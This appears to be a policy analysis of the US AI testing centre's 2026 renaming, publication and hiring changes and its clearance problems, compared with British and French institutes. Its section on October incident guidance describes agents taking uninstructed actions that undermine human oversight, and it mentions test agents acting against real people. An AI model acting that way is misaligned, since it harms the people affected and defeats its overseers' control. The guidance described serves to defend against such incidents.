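Trump's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Trump instead applied the term to everything that existing law defines as AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A program that ranks job applications would qualify, so the new name did not change the centre's subject.

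Its mission hardly changed either. The six duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST also kept the name "Department of Defense", though Trump had by then ordered agencies to replace it with "Department of War". NIST probably made the "SI" change without reviewing much else.

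The centre's duties in the text therefore still include leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. This description of its work had been incomplete since the May agreements with companies, which also covered classified testing. The duty can be reconciled with those agreements because another of the six duties is to develop and conduct evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The centre would lead the unclassified tests and take part in classified ones that other agencies lead.

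### The reported link to a White House office

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The headline presents the arrangement as already in place, but the text describes a request and "ongoing conversations".

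On paper the centre still reported directly to the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, who was also its acting head. A permanent, full-time director would have been better placed to object if a White House official asked for changes to a report.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or tone down findings on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

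Nobody has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. The informality is still a problem, because there is no written rule on who may delay or edit a report. The British institute also works close to the head of government, inside the Cabinet Office, but it has a full-time director and publishes detailed scores for named American models.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his council of science and technology advisers to report on risks. The statement also promised continued American leadership but did not address the reporting line.

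The centre's independence may soon matter more. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The centre is an obvious candidate to do this because it already has testing agreements with the main developers. If chosen, it might have to report that companies had broken a deal the president negotiated himself.

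### What the centre stopped publishing and what it did not

The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's news page lists several publications from after June, when officials reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Most entries have no date, but the page appears to run from newest to oldest, so their order gives rough dates.

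| Kind of publication | Before the reported halt | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | Resumed: GLM-5.2 on 17 July; GLM-5.3 between mid-August and mid-October |
| Assessments of American models | Two, with the British institute, in late 2024 | No separate assessment listed |
| Joint work with the British institute | The same two reports | One item, after 17 July and before the GLM-5.3 assessment |
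| Guidance and methods | Several, including a report on the statistics of evaluations | Continued: incident guidance on 16 October, then a draft on measuring uplift |

The pause on Chinese models was short. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the press reported the halt, and the centre published its assessment of the model a month later. NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, but warned that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The assessment compared Chinese and American models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

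GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, and the centre assessed it too. Both reports fit the administration's interests, since an unflattering report on a Chinese product may help American companies sell their own.

It is less clear what happened to reports on American models. None appears separately on the news page after June, but the centre had not published them regularly before then either. Its two detailed reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from 2024. The halt may have stopped reports close to publication, or mainly prevented new ones. The joint item with the British institute could also concern an American model.

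Further down, the Associated Press article makes a narrower and more accurate claim, describing a halt to reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. It dates Congress's questions about this to August, though Senator Ted Budd had already written to the White House in June. Another possibility is that assessments stopped again in the autumn. The news page shows no report on a model after the October guidance, but a gap of less than two months is weak evidence that they stopped.

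#### The October guidance on incidents

The centre wrote its most substantial autumn publication with the NSA and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Build technical controls and train staff to respond.
- **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
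- **Respond.** Preserve evidence, and limit or shut down the activity.
- **Recover.** Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report.** Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The guidance applies to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. It excludes attacks that a hacker directs through an agent. It would presumably cover the British institute's July 2026 incident, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

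NSA (2026) announced the guidance under the name of its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. The document is marked for sharing without restriction. Joint work with an intelligence agency can evidently produce open publications, at least when the subject is how to prevent accidents rather than what a particular model can do.

NIST also published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI incidents held in May with more than 400 participants. The report came from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, so it is not evidence of what the centre itself could publish.

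#### The draft on uplift

The newest item on the news page is a draft on evaluating "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do. A typical study compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. It might measure office workers' productivity, which the centre's applied systems team studies, or whether the model helps novices make more progress on dangerous laboratory work.

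NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. If the comment period is about three months, NIST released the draft in late November, after the Associated Press article. Commenting gives outside researchers a way to influence the centre's methods without a clearance, American citizenship or a government job.

### The halt in hiring

None of the centre's six teams was hiring on 30 September, according to the careers page that NIST updated that day. The centre was still advertising for a biologist in May, so hiring stopped some time after that.

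NIST gave no reason. The federal financial year ended on the day of the update, so managers may not have known what they could spend. They may also have been waiting for a permanent director. Both could be true without anyone having decided to shrink the centre, but the Associated Press reported that people had been leaving, so without recruitment it would shrink anyway.

The centre had few people and little money, but its workload had not fallen to match. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, which NIST said in September were "as important as ever". The centre would have to neglect some of them or rely more on other agencies. Those with the most relevant expertise include the NSA and the Energy Department.

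### The growing role of intelligence officials

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. It has four leaders, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026):

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
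- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Giella describes Clayton as the leader of the four.

None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. The group is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI developers, while NIST still calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. The two roles could be compatible if the group handled policy and the centre did the technical work. But a company with a serious disagreement over a test would now have good reason to go to Clayton first.

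Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence side a senior role in AI policy that the June order had not given it. It did not move the existing testing centre or revive the May proposal for one under his office.

Kupor may matter more to the centre's recruitment, because OPM oversees the federal hiring rules and has to set up the reserve of vetted AI experts that Trump ordered in June. It is unclear whether the centre could draw on that reserve.

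In November Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, whose head the NSA director must consult before deciding whether a model needs special handling. Because Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, the consultation is a weaker outside check while he holds both posts. The cyber office's previous head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who reportedly told the centre in June to pause its reports. Clayton could in principle reverse or extend that instruction. It is unclear from the Associated Press article whether the office it described was the cyber office. If it was, the centre's staff would also be reporting informally to the Director of National Intelligence.

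The NSA, meanwhile, was planning a new AI centre. If that centre tests companies' models, it will compete with CAISSI for the few people who understand advanced AI and already hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. If it mainly helps the NSA use AI in its own operations, CAISSI could keep its role in testing but might still lose staff to the new centre. In either case, CAISSI would have an advantage in work that the NSA is badly placed to do, such as publishing methods, testing for biological risks and working with researchers who have no clearance.

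### Proposals in Congress

Since 2025 the administration has twice renamed the centre, and rewritten its duties, without a vote in Congress. A later commerce secretary could do the same. Legislation could make the centre harder to change, but by early December Congress had passed no law setting its duties, budget or place in government.

The July bill to raise the centre's annual funding to $20 million had evidently not taken effect by November, when ABC News still reported $10 million. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. An annual budget of $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's, not counting the extra money Britain announced in October.

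Representative Lori Trahan's bill to put a civilian agency in charge, which would conflict with the June order's reliance on the NSA, had not become law by early December. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and she would then have to reintroduce it.

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Congress proposed legislative wording for the new terminology, according to Open Magazine. A new definition could affect the centre more than the new name did. If Congress limited "Super Intelligence" (SI) to systems that exceed human abilities, a mission written entirely in terms of SI might no longer cover ordinary models, including smaller ones that could help someone make a weapon.

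Congress may not adopt Trump's use of "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use the term only for the most advanced language models, those that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. That is much closer to the industry's usage than to Trump's.

To settle the disputes of 2026, a law would have to specify who appoints the director, who may withhold a report and on what grounds, and when Congress receives the classified results. If Congress gave the centre only more money or a statutory name, officials could still tell it not to publish, and the White House could still make informal requests to its staff.

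## What the changes did to mixed teams

Both AI institutes depend on mixed teams, which combine researchers from companies and universities with civil servants or security officials. While Adam Beaumont was its interim director, the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff from industry, academia and non-profits, and some of its policy and operations staff came from the national-security community. The American centre had just over 20 staff in 2025.

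Closer ties with security agencies could harm mixed teams by shrinking the pool of candidates, making recruits wait before they can do the full job, dividing cleared staff from uncleared staff, and making it harder to publish or return to open research.

### A smaller pool of candidates

The American centre's citizenship rule excludes a large part of the country's AI workforce. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

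International students hold about 70% of the full-time graduate places in AI-related subjects at American universities, according to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in these fields. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 recruits Meta's chief executive named to a new research laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

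None of these figures measures the share of experienced researchers who lack US citizenship. Some people who took a first degree in Beijing have since become US citizens and are legally eligible for a clearance. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and worked in the United States in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Some have presumably naturalised, though investigators would still ask about relatives in China.

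There seems to be no comparable figure for Britain. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) shows that Britain became more attractive to top AI researchers between 2019 and 2022, but not how many of them were foreign. Even that number would be an incomplete guide to who could get clearance, because the residence periods required for British clearances also count against citizens who have worked abroad.

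Even a perfect national figure for the foreign share would not show how many good applicants an institute lost. Suppose 1,000 people in the United States could do a general testing job and 600 of them are not citizens. The centre could still choose from 400 people for a few posts, and would probably find someone nearly as good. Now suppose only ten people have both worked with pathogens and tested language models on the subject, and again 60% are not citizens. If two of the remaining four won't leave their companies and one doesn't want to be vetted, the centre has one candidate.

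The second case is closer to the jobs with the strictest rules. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, examines how the US government could bring in technical experts during an AI crisis. Interviewees stressed that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a field such as biosecurity are extremely rare, and one said such people keep leaving government.

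Pay may well keep more people away than clearance does. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, 2026) reports that ordinary federal salaries stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. The paper, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, lists the main barriers as slow hiring, low pay and the poor reputation of government work, and does not include clearance. It also reports that Tech Force, a federal programme with about 1,000 places for technologists, drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Many people evidently want to do this kind of work, although an expression of interest is little evidence of ability.

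The renamings probably had little effect on the pool, because they did not change the nationality rules. The removal of Collin Burns may have discouraged Americans who had worked at Anthropic, regardless of their chances of passing vetting.

### Delay before a recruit can do the full job

Waiting for a clearance is a particular problem at an AI institute, because models change quickly and many recruits come for only a year. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months on average, and that Top Secret with SCI takes at least six months and often a year or more. These estimates are longer than the official average, partly because SCI needs a separate approval and partly because the official average leaves out the slowest cases.

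A researcher on a one-year appointment who waited six months for a clearance would have half the year left for secret work, and one who waited a year would have none.

Hiring adds to the delay from vetting, since even the faster federal routes routinely take three to six months. If an agency finished hiring someone before it began a Top Secret investigation, the two steps could easily take nine months or more. Another agency may also take weeks or months to accept an existing clearance, so the centre could not count on borrowing a cleared scientist from another department at short notice.

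Recruits can do a good deal before they are cleared. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) describes his move from Google DeepMind to the British institute. He accepted the job in December 2023 and started in April 2024. He spent the months between on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics, and does not mention vetting. Within days of starting, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit that May.

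Irving was a research director working on a document meant for publication. A junior biologist hired to study secret threat reporting would have less to do in the first months than he did. The British institute's September 2026 biology advert apparently allowed recruits to start with SC and get DV later, but until then the biologist would still be unable to see some of what colleagues see.

### How a partly cleared team can make mistakes

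Suppose a British team of six tests an unreleased model for biological risk. Priya, a virologist, leads the team, and Tom is an official who deals with the intelligence agencies. Both have DV. Two software engineers, a statistician and a laboratory biologist have only BPSS.

The British institute largely avoids this situation by requiring DV of most of its chemistry and biology scientists. The example better describes the American centre, or a British team in which several recruits are still waiting for DV.

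| Task | Who can do it | Who can check it | What could go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the threat information | Priya and Tom | Each other, but Tom is not a biologist | Priya misunderstands which laboratory step matters |
| Write the test | All six, using an unclassified brief from Priya | All six for quality; only Priya and Tom for relevance | The team writes good questions about the wrong step |
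| Run the test and read the scores | All six, though the engineers run the software | The engineers and the statistician | A technical fault affects the one score that matters |
| Compare the scores with the threat | Priya and Tom | Each other | They read too much into a small number of answers |
| Advise ministers | Priya and Tom on everything; the others on the unclassified results | Cleared scientists elsewhere, if anyone asks them | The statistician's doubts never reach the minister |

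An intelligence report suggests that a hostile group has most of what it needs but keeps failing at one laboratory step. Priya can't tell her uncleared colleagues which step, because that would reveal what the agencies know. So she asks them for 20 questions on each of ten steps, which hides the one that matters.

The model gets half the questions right on nine of the steps. On the tenth, where the group is stuck, it gets 18 out of 20. Its average is 54%, up from the previous model's 50%, so the engineers report a small improvement. Priya looks at the score for each step and is alarmed, and she and Tom tell ministers that the model has almost mastered the crucial step.

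The statistician could have told her that 20 questions are too few to support that advice. A model that would get 75% right in the long run scores 18 or more about one time in eleven. But he doesn't know that anyone is relying on a single step, so he has no reason to raise it.

The opposite mistake is just as possible. If the model refused to answer eight of the 20 crucial questions and the software counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the model would look safer than it is. The engineers might well investigate if they knew this step mattered most, but they see it as one of ten steps. Priya knows it matters but may not think to ask how the software treats refusals.

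Teams without secrets make mistakes like these too, and a careful team could prevent most of them by reporting each step separately, with its margin of error and the number of refusals. Scientists at Dstl, the defence laboratory, could also check Priya's reading of the intelligence. Secrecy makes it less likely that a colleague will catch the mistakes by chance.

#### What staff and former staff describe

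First-hand accounts of the British institute don't describe a divide. Irving writes that some of his favourite experiences were meetings between experts in machine learning, the civil service, law and policy. He also thinks friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom.

The American centre's early staff seem to have been close as well. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalls a team retreat in summer 2024 with only 20 to 25 people. A colleague thanked everyone for turning down better pay in industry. Reich replied that they were working on the century's most consequential technology in the legitimate institutions of a democracy, and asked who would rather work at a bad start-up.

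Both accounts are good evidence about morale but weaker evidence about clearance, which neither man mentions. Both men held senior posts, and by the end Irving was researching alignment, where little is secret. The people who could best describe a divide, such as an uncleared biologist on a partly cleared team, are probably also the least free to write about it.

#### National laboratories that mix open and secret work

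American weapons laboratories have combined open and secret research for decades, partly by keeping them in different places. For example, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share a campus in California, outside their secure areas, where scientists can work with outsiders on unclassified projects. One person interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI thought that the national laboratories were less short of AI staff than other parts of government, though they too had trouble recruiting. These laboratories evidently can attract good people while mixing the two kinds of work, but they have thousands of staff and can afford separate buildings and managers, which a centre with about 20 people can't.

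NIST's physics laboratories show what can happen to mixed teams when managers suddenly change who may work in them. In early 2026, when NIST was planning its limits on foreign researchers, a graduate student told Physics Today that an experiment a foreign colleague had spent years building would sit unused for months or be taken apart for parts without that colleague. A senior scientist said that managers had advised staff to hire an American, have a foreigner train them "and then get rid of the foreigner".

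The changes also harmed Americans and companies. Maya Miklos, a US citizen studying at a joint NIST and university institute, expected recruiting even US citizens to become harder. The head of Icarus Quantum, which used NIST's facilities, said his company would leave Colorado because of the changes, Boulder Reporting Lab reported.

The dispute was about nationality rather than clearance. AI tests are easier to hand over than a delicate physics experiment because another engineer can usually read the code, but a new engineer would still have to learn why a colleague had rejected certain questions or distrusted a particular score.

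### How France arranged its institute

France gave defence officials a formal role in its AI institute from the start. INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, began in early 2025. The general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies and has no large staff of its own. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and the government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, PEReN. ANSSI belongs to the defence secretariat, while Inria is a public research body whose scientists publish widely and come from many countries.

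Researchers can contribute to INESIA while keeping their jobs and employment terms at Inria, which should keep the range of candidates wide and protect their freedom to publish. In Britain, a researcher who joins the AI Security Institute usually moves into the civil service, at least for a time. The French arrangement also lets defence officials lead coordination without automatically making each member's work secret.

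INESIA's model could give Priya and the statistician fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding, though. In the six-person example, they sit in the same office and can discuss how the test works, but under INESIA, Priya might be at ANSSI and the statistician at Inria. There seems to be no public account of how many people working on INESIA's evaluations have clearances, or of how its members handle secret results, so it is too early to call it a better model.

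### Publishing and returning to open research

People who have seen secret material must keep protecting it after they leave government. A biologist who learned from intelligence why a certain result is dangerous might need official approval to publish related work after moving to a university. This restriction hurts young researchers most, because they need papers to get their next job.

The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and research objectives. A former employee may therefore be unable to show a future employer some of their best work, or even explain its purpose. In the United States, the reported halt to the centre's assessments in June 2026 showed that even unclassified work could become unpublishable at short notice.

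By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute says its cyber team offers recruits chances to publish and work with outsiders, and money for conferences. Institute staff also write fairly freely in public. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, for example, Bloom discusses his team's goals for monitoring and auditing AI systems and mentions a large forthcoming report.

Irving's account is the most useful here because he changed his mind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave the need for better coordination between AI developers and society as one reason for the move. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy. He later called that expectation "a bad take", because he found far more room for independent research outside the companies than he had expected. In 2026 he decided to return to California for family reasons and start a non-profit that will do alignment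 research, while continuing to advise the institute.

Government work can give someone from an AI company more freedom to publish, since companies guard their own secrets, while a university researcher is more likely to lose some of that freedom. Reich also went back to his university. He left the American institute in January 2025, partly to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects and partly because he was unsure of the institute's future. In March he said that most of the people hired under President Biden were still there after the change of government.

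Irving and Reich both worked on subjects they could discuss openly. A better test would be someone who held DV clearance in the British chemistry and biology team and then tried to return to a university, but there seems to be no public account by such a person.

### The Institute for Law & AI's plan for a crisis

The November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI and its partners deals with a harder version of the same problem. In a crisis, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or a biological threat, the US government might need outside experts within days or weeks, and most of them work for companies, universities and non-profits.

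The report covers several barriers besides the time that clearance takes:

- **Drug use.** Agencies treat past use inconsistently. Many regard illegal use within the past year as disqualifying, including marijuana that is legal in the applicant's state.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Company researchers often own shares in their employers. Few would sell them for a few weeks of public service, and restrictions on later work can last much longer than the job.
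- **Hiring staff.** Federal recruiters are often overstretched and may not know enough about AI to judge specialists. Agencies may also compete for the same people.
- **Incentives.** A company is least willing to lend its experts during a crisis, when it needs them most.

Each existing hiring route solves part of the problem. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and non-profits lend staff and share the cost, but excludes companies. Reich came to the American institute on loan from Stanford and joked that one of his main qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, who may come from companies but may not do work that regular employees already do. A third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but does not allow salary costs to be shared.

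The report mainly proposes a national reserve of experts whom the government would clear in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs until an agency called on them. As special government employees, a status with somewhat looser ethics rules, they could serve up to 130 days a year. NIST could host the reserve, but the American centre already had a heavy workload and little experience of emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a scheme it ran.

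The other proposals are to list the AI experts agencies already have, sign contracts for emergency help in advance, create a hiring power that covers companies, speed up clearances and train recruiters. Most are sensible and fairly cheap. But the plan leaves out non-citizens, who, as the report acknowledges, are a significant share of AI experts in the country. It is also designed for short emergencies, so it would not fill a permanent post at the centre.

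### How well the remedies work

#### Clearing people in advance

Clearing specialists in advance directly addresses delay. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 specialists would cost just over half a million dollars, or roughly 5% of the centre's annual budget of about $10 million. Salvador and his co-authors proposed a larger scheme, a part-time Tech Force Reserve at the Pentagon with $100 million for pay and clearances. In June 2026 Trump ordered a reserve of vetted AI experts, so the idea has support in government.

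In Britain, a sponsor has to confirm that a particular role needs a clearance, which makes it harder to clear researchers who might be useful later. Unused clearances eventually lapse in both countries. American contractors need a new clearance if they have had no access to secret material for more than two years.

Clearing people in advance doesn't help those who aren't eligible. It also creates a conflict of interest if reservists keep their jobs, since an engineer from one AI company might test a rival's model. Agencies could keep reservists away from competitors' models, but in a small field that might rule out the people who know most.

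Interim clearances can let people start several months earlier, but some agencies restrict the holders so much that they can do little useful work.

#### Separating open and secret tasks

Keeping cleared and uncleared work separate leaves the largest hiring pool and the most freedom to publish, because an uncleared engineer can build a test and describe the method in a paper. The American centre's biology notices roughly follow this pattern.

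The drawback is the kind of error in the six-person example. The skills of the cleared people matter as much as their number. Priya's team would have been better off with a cleared engineer or statistician than with a second cleared person who could not check the software. A manager who can get only two clearances should spread them across different skills, even if the second person takes longer to vet.

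#### Using outside partners

Outside partners can employ people the government can't. These partners are most useful for open tests, because their staff need clearance for secret ones just as civil servants do. Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are a partial exception because they already have many cleared staff. They are independent organisations with government sponsors.

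The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends them for the work that Trump's June order requires. It notes that their agreements restrict work for outsiders, which should make them less dependent on AI companies. It also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that can receive powerful models early. A research group could then find out what it needed to change before applying.

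Partners still need supervision, and a centre of about 20 people could easily give them more testing than it could check. American contractors may not direct federal employees, and agencies must have enough in-house expertise to judge a contractor's work. The Commerce Department also lacks a flexible type of research agreement that Congress has given to the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

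#### Writing unclassified summaries

Summaries take few resources to produce and help uncleared staff, AI companies and the public. The Energy Department's list of warning signs for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic used to build its classifier, shows that officials can turn secret knowledge into something usable. But readers can't tell what the writer left out or misunderstood, so a second cleared scientist should compare each important summary with the original.

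A summary can improve the test without revealing the threat. Priya could have told the statistician that ministers might act on the score for a single step, without saying which one. He would probably have asked for 100 questions on each step instead of 20. A model with a true success rate of 75% would then have less than one chance in a thousand of scoring 90% or better.
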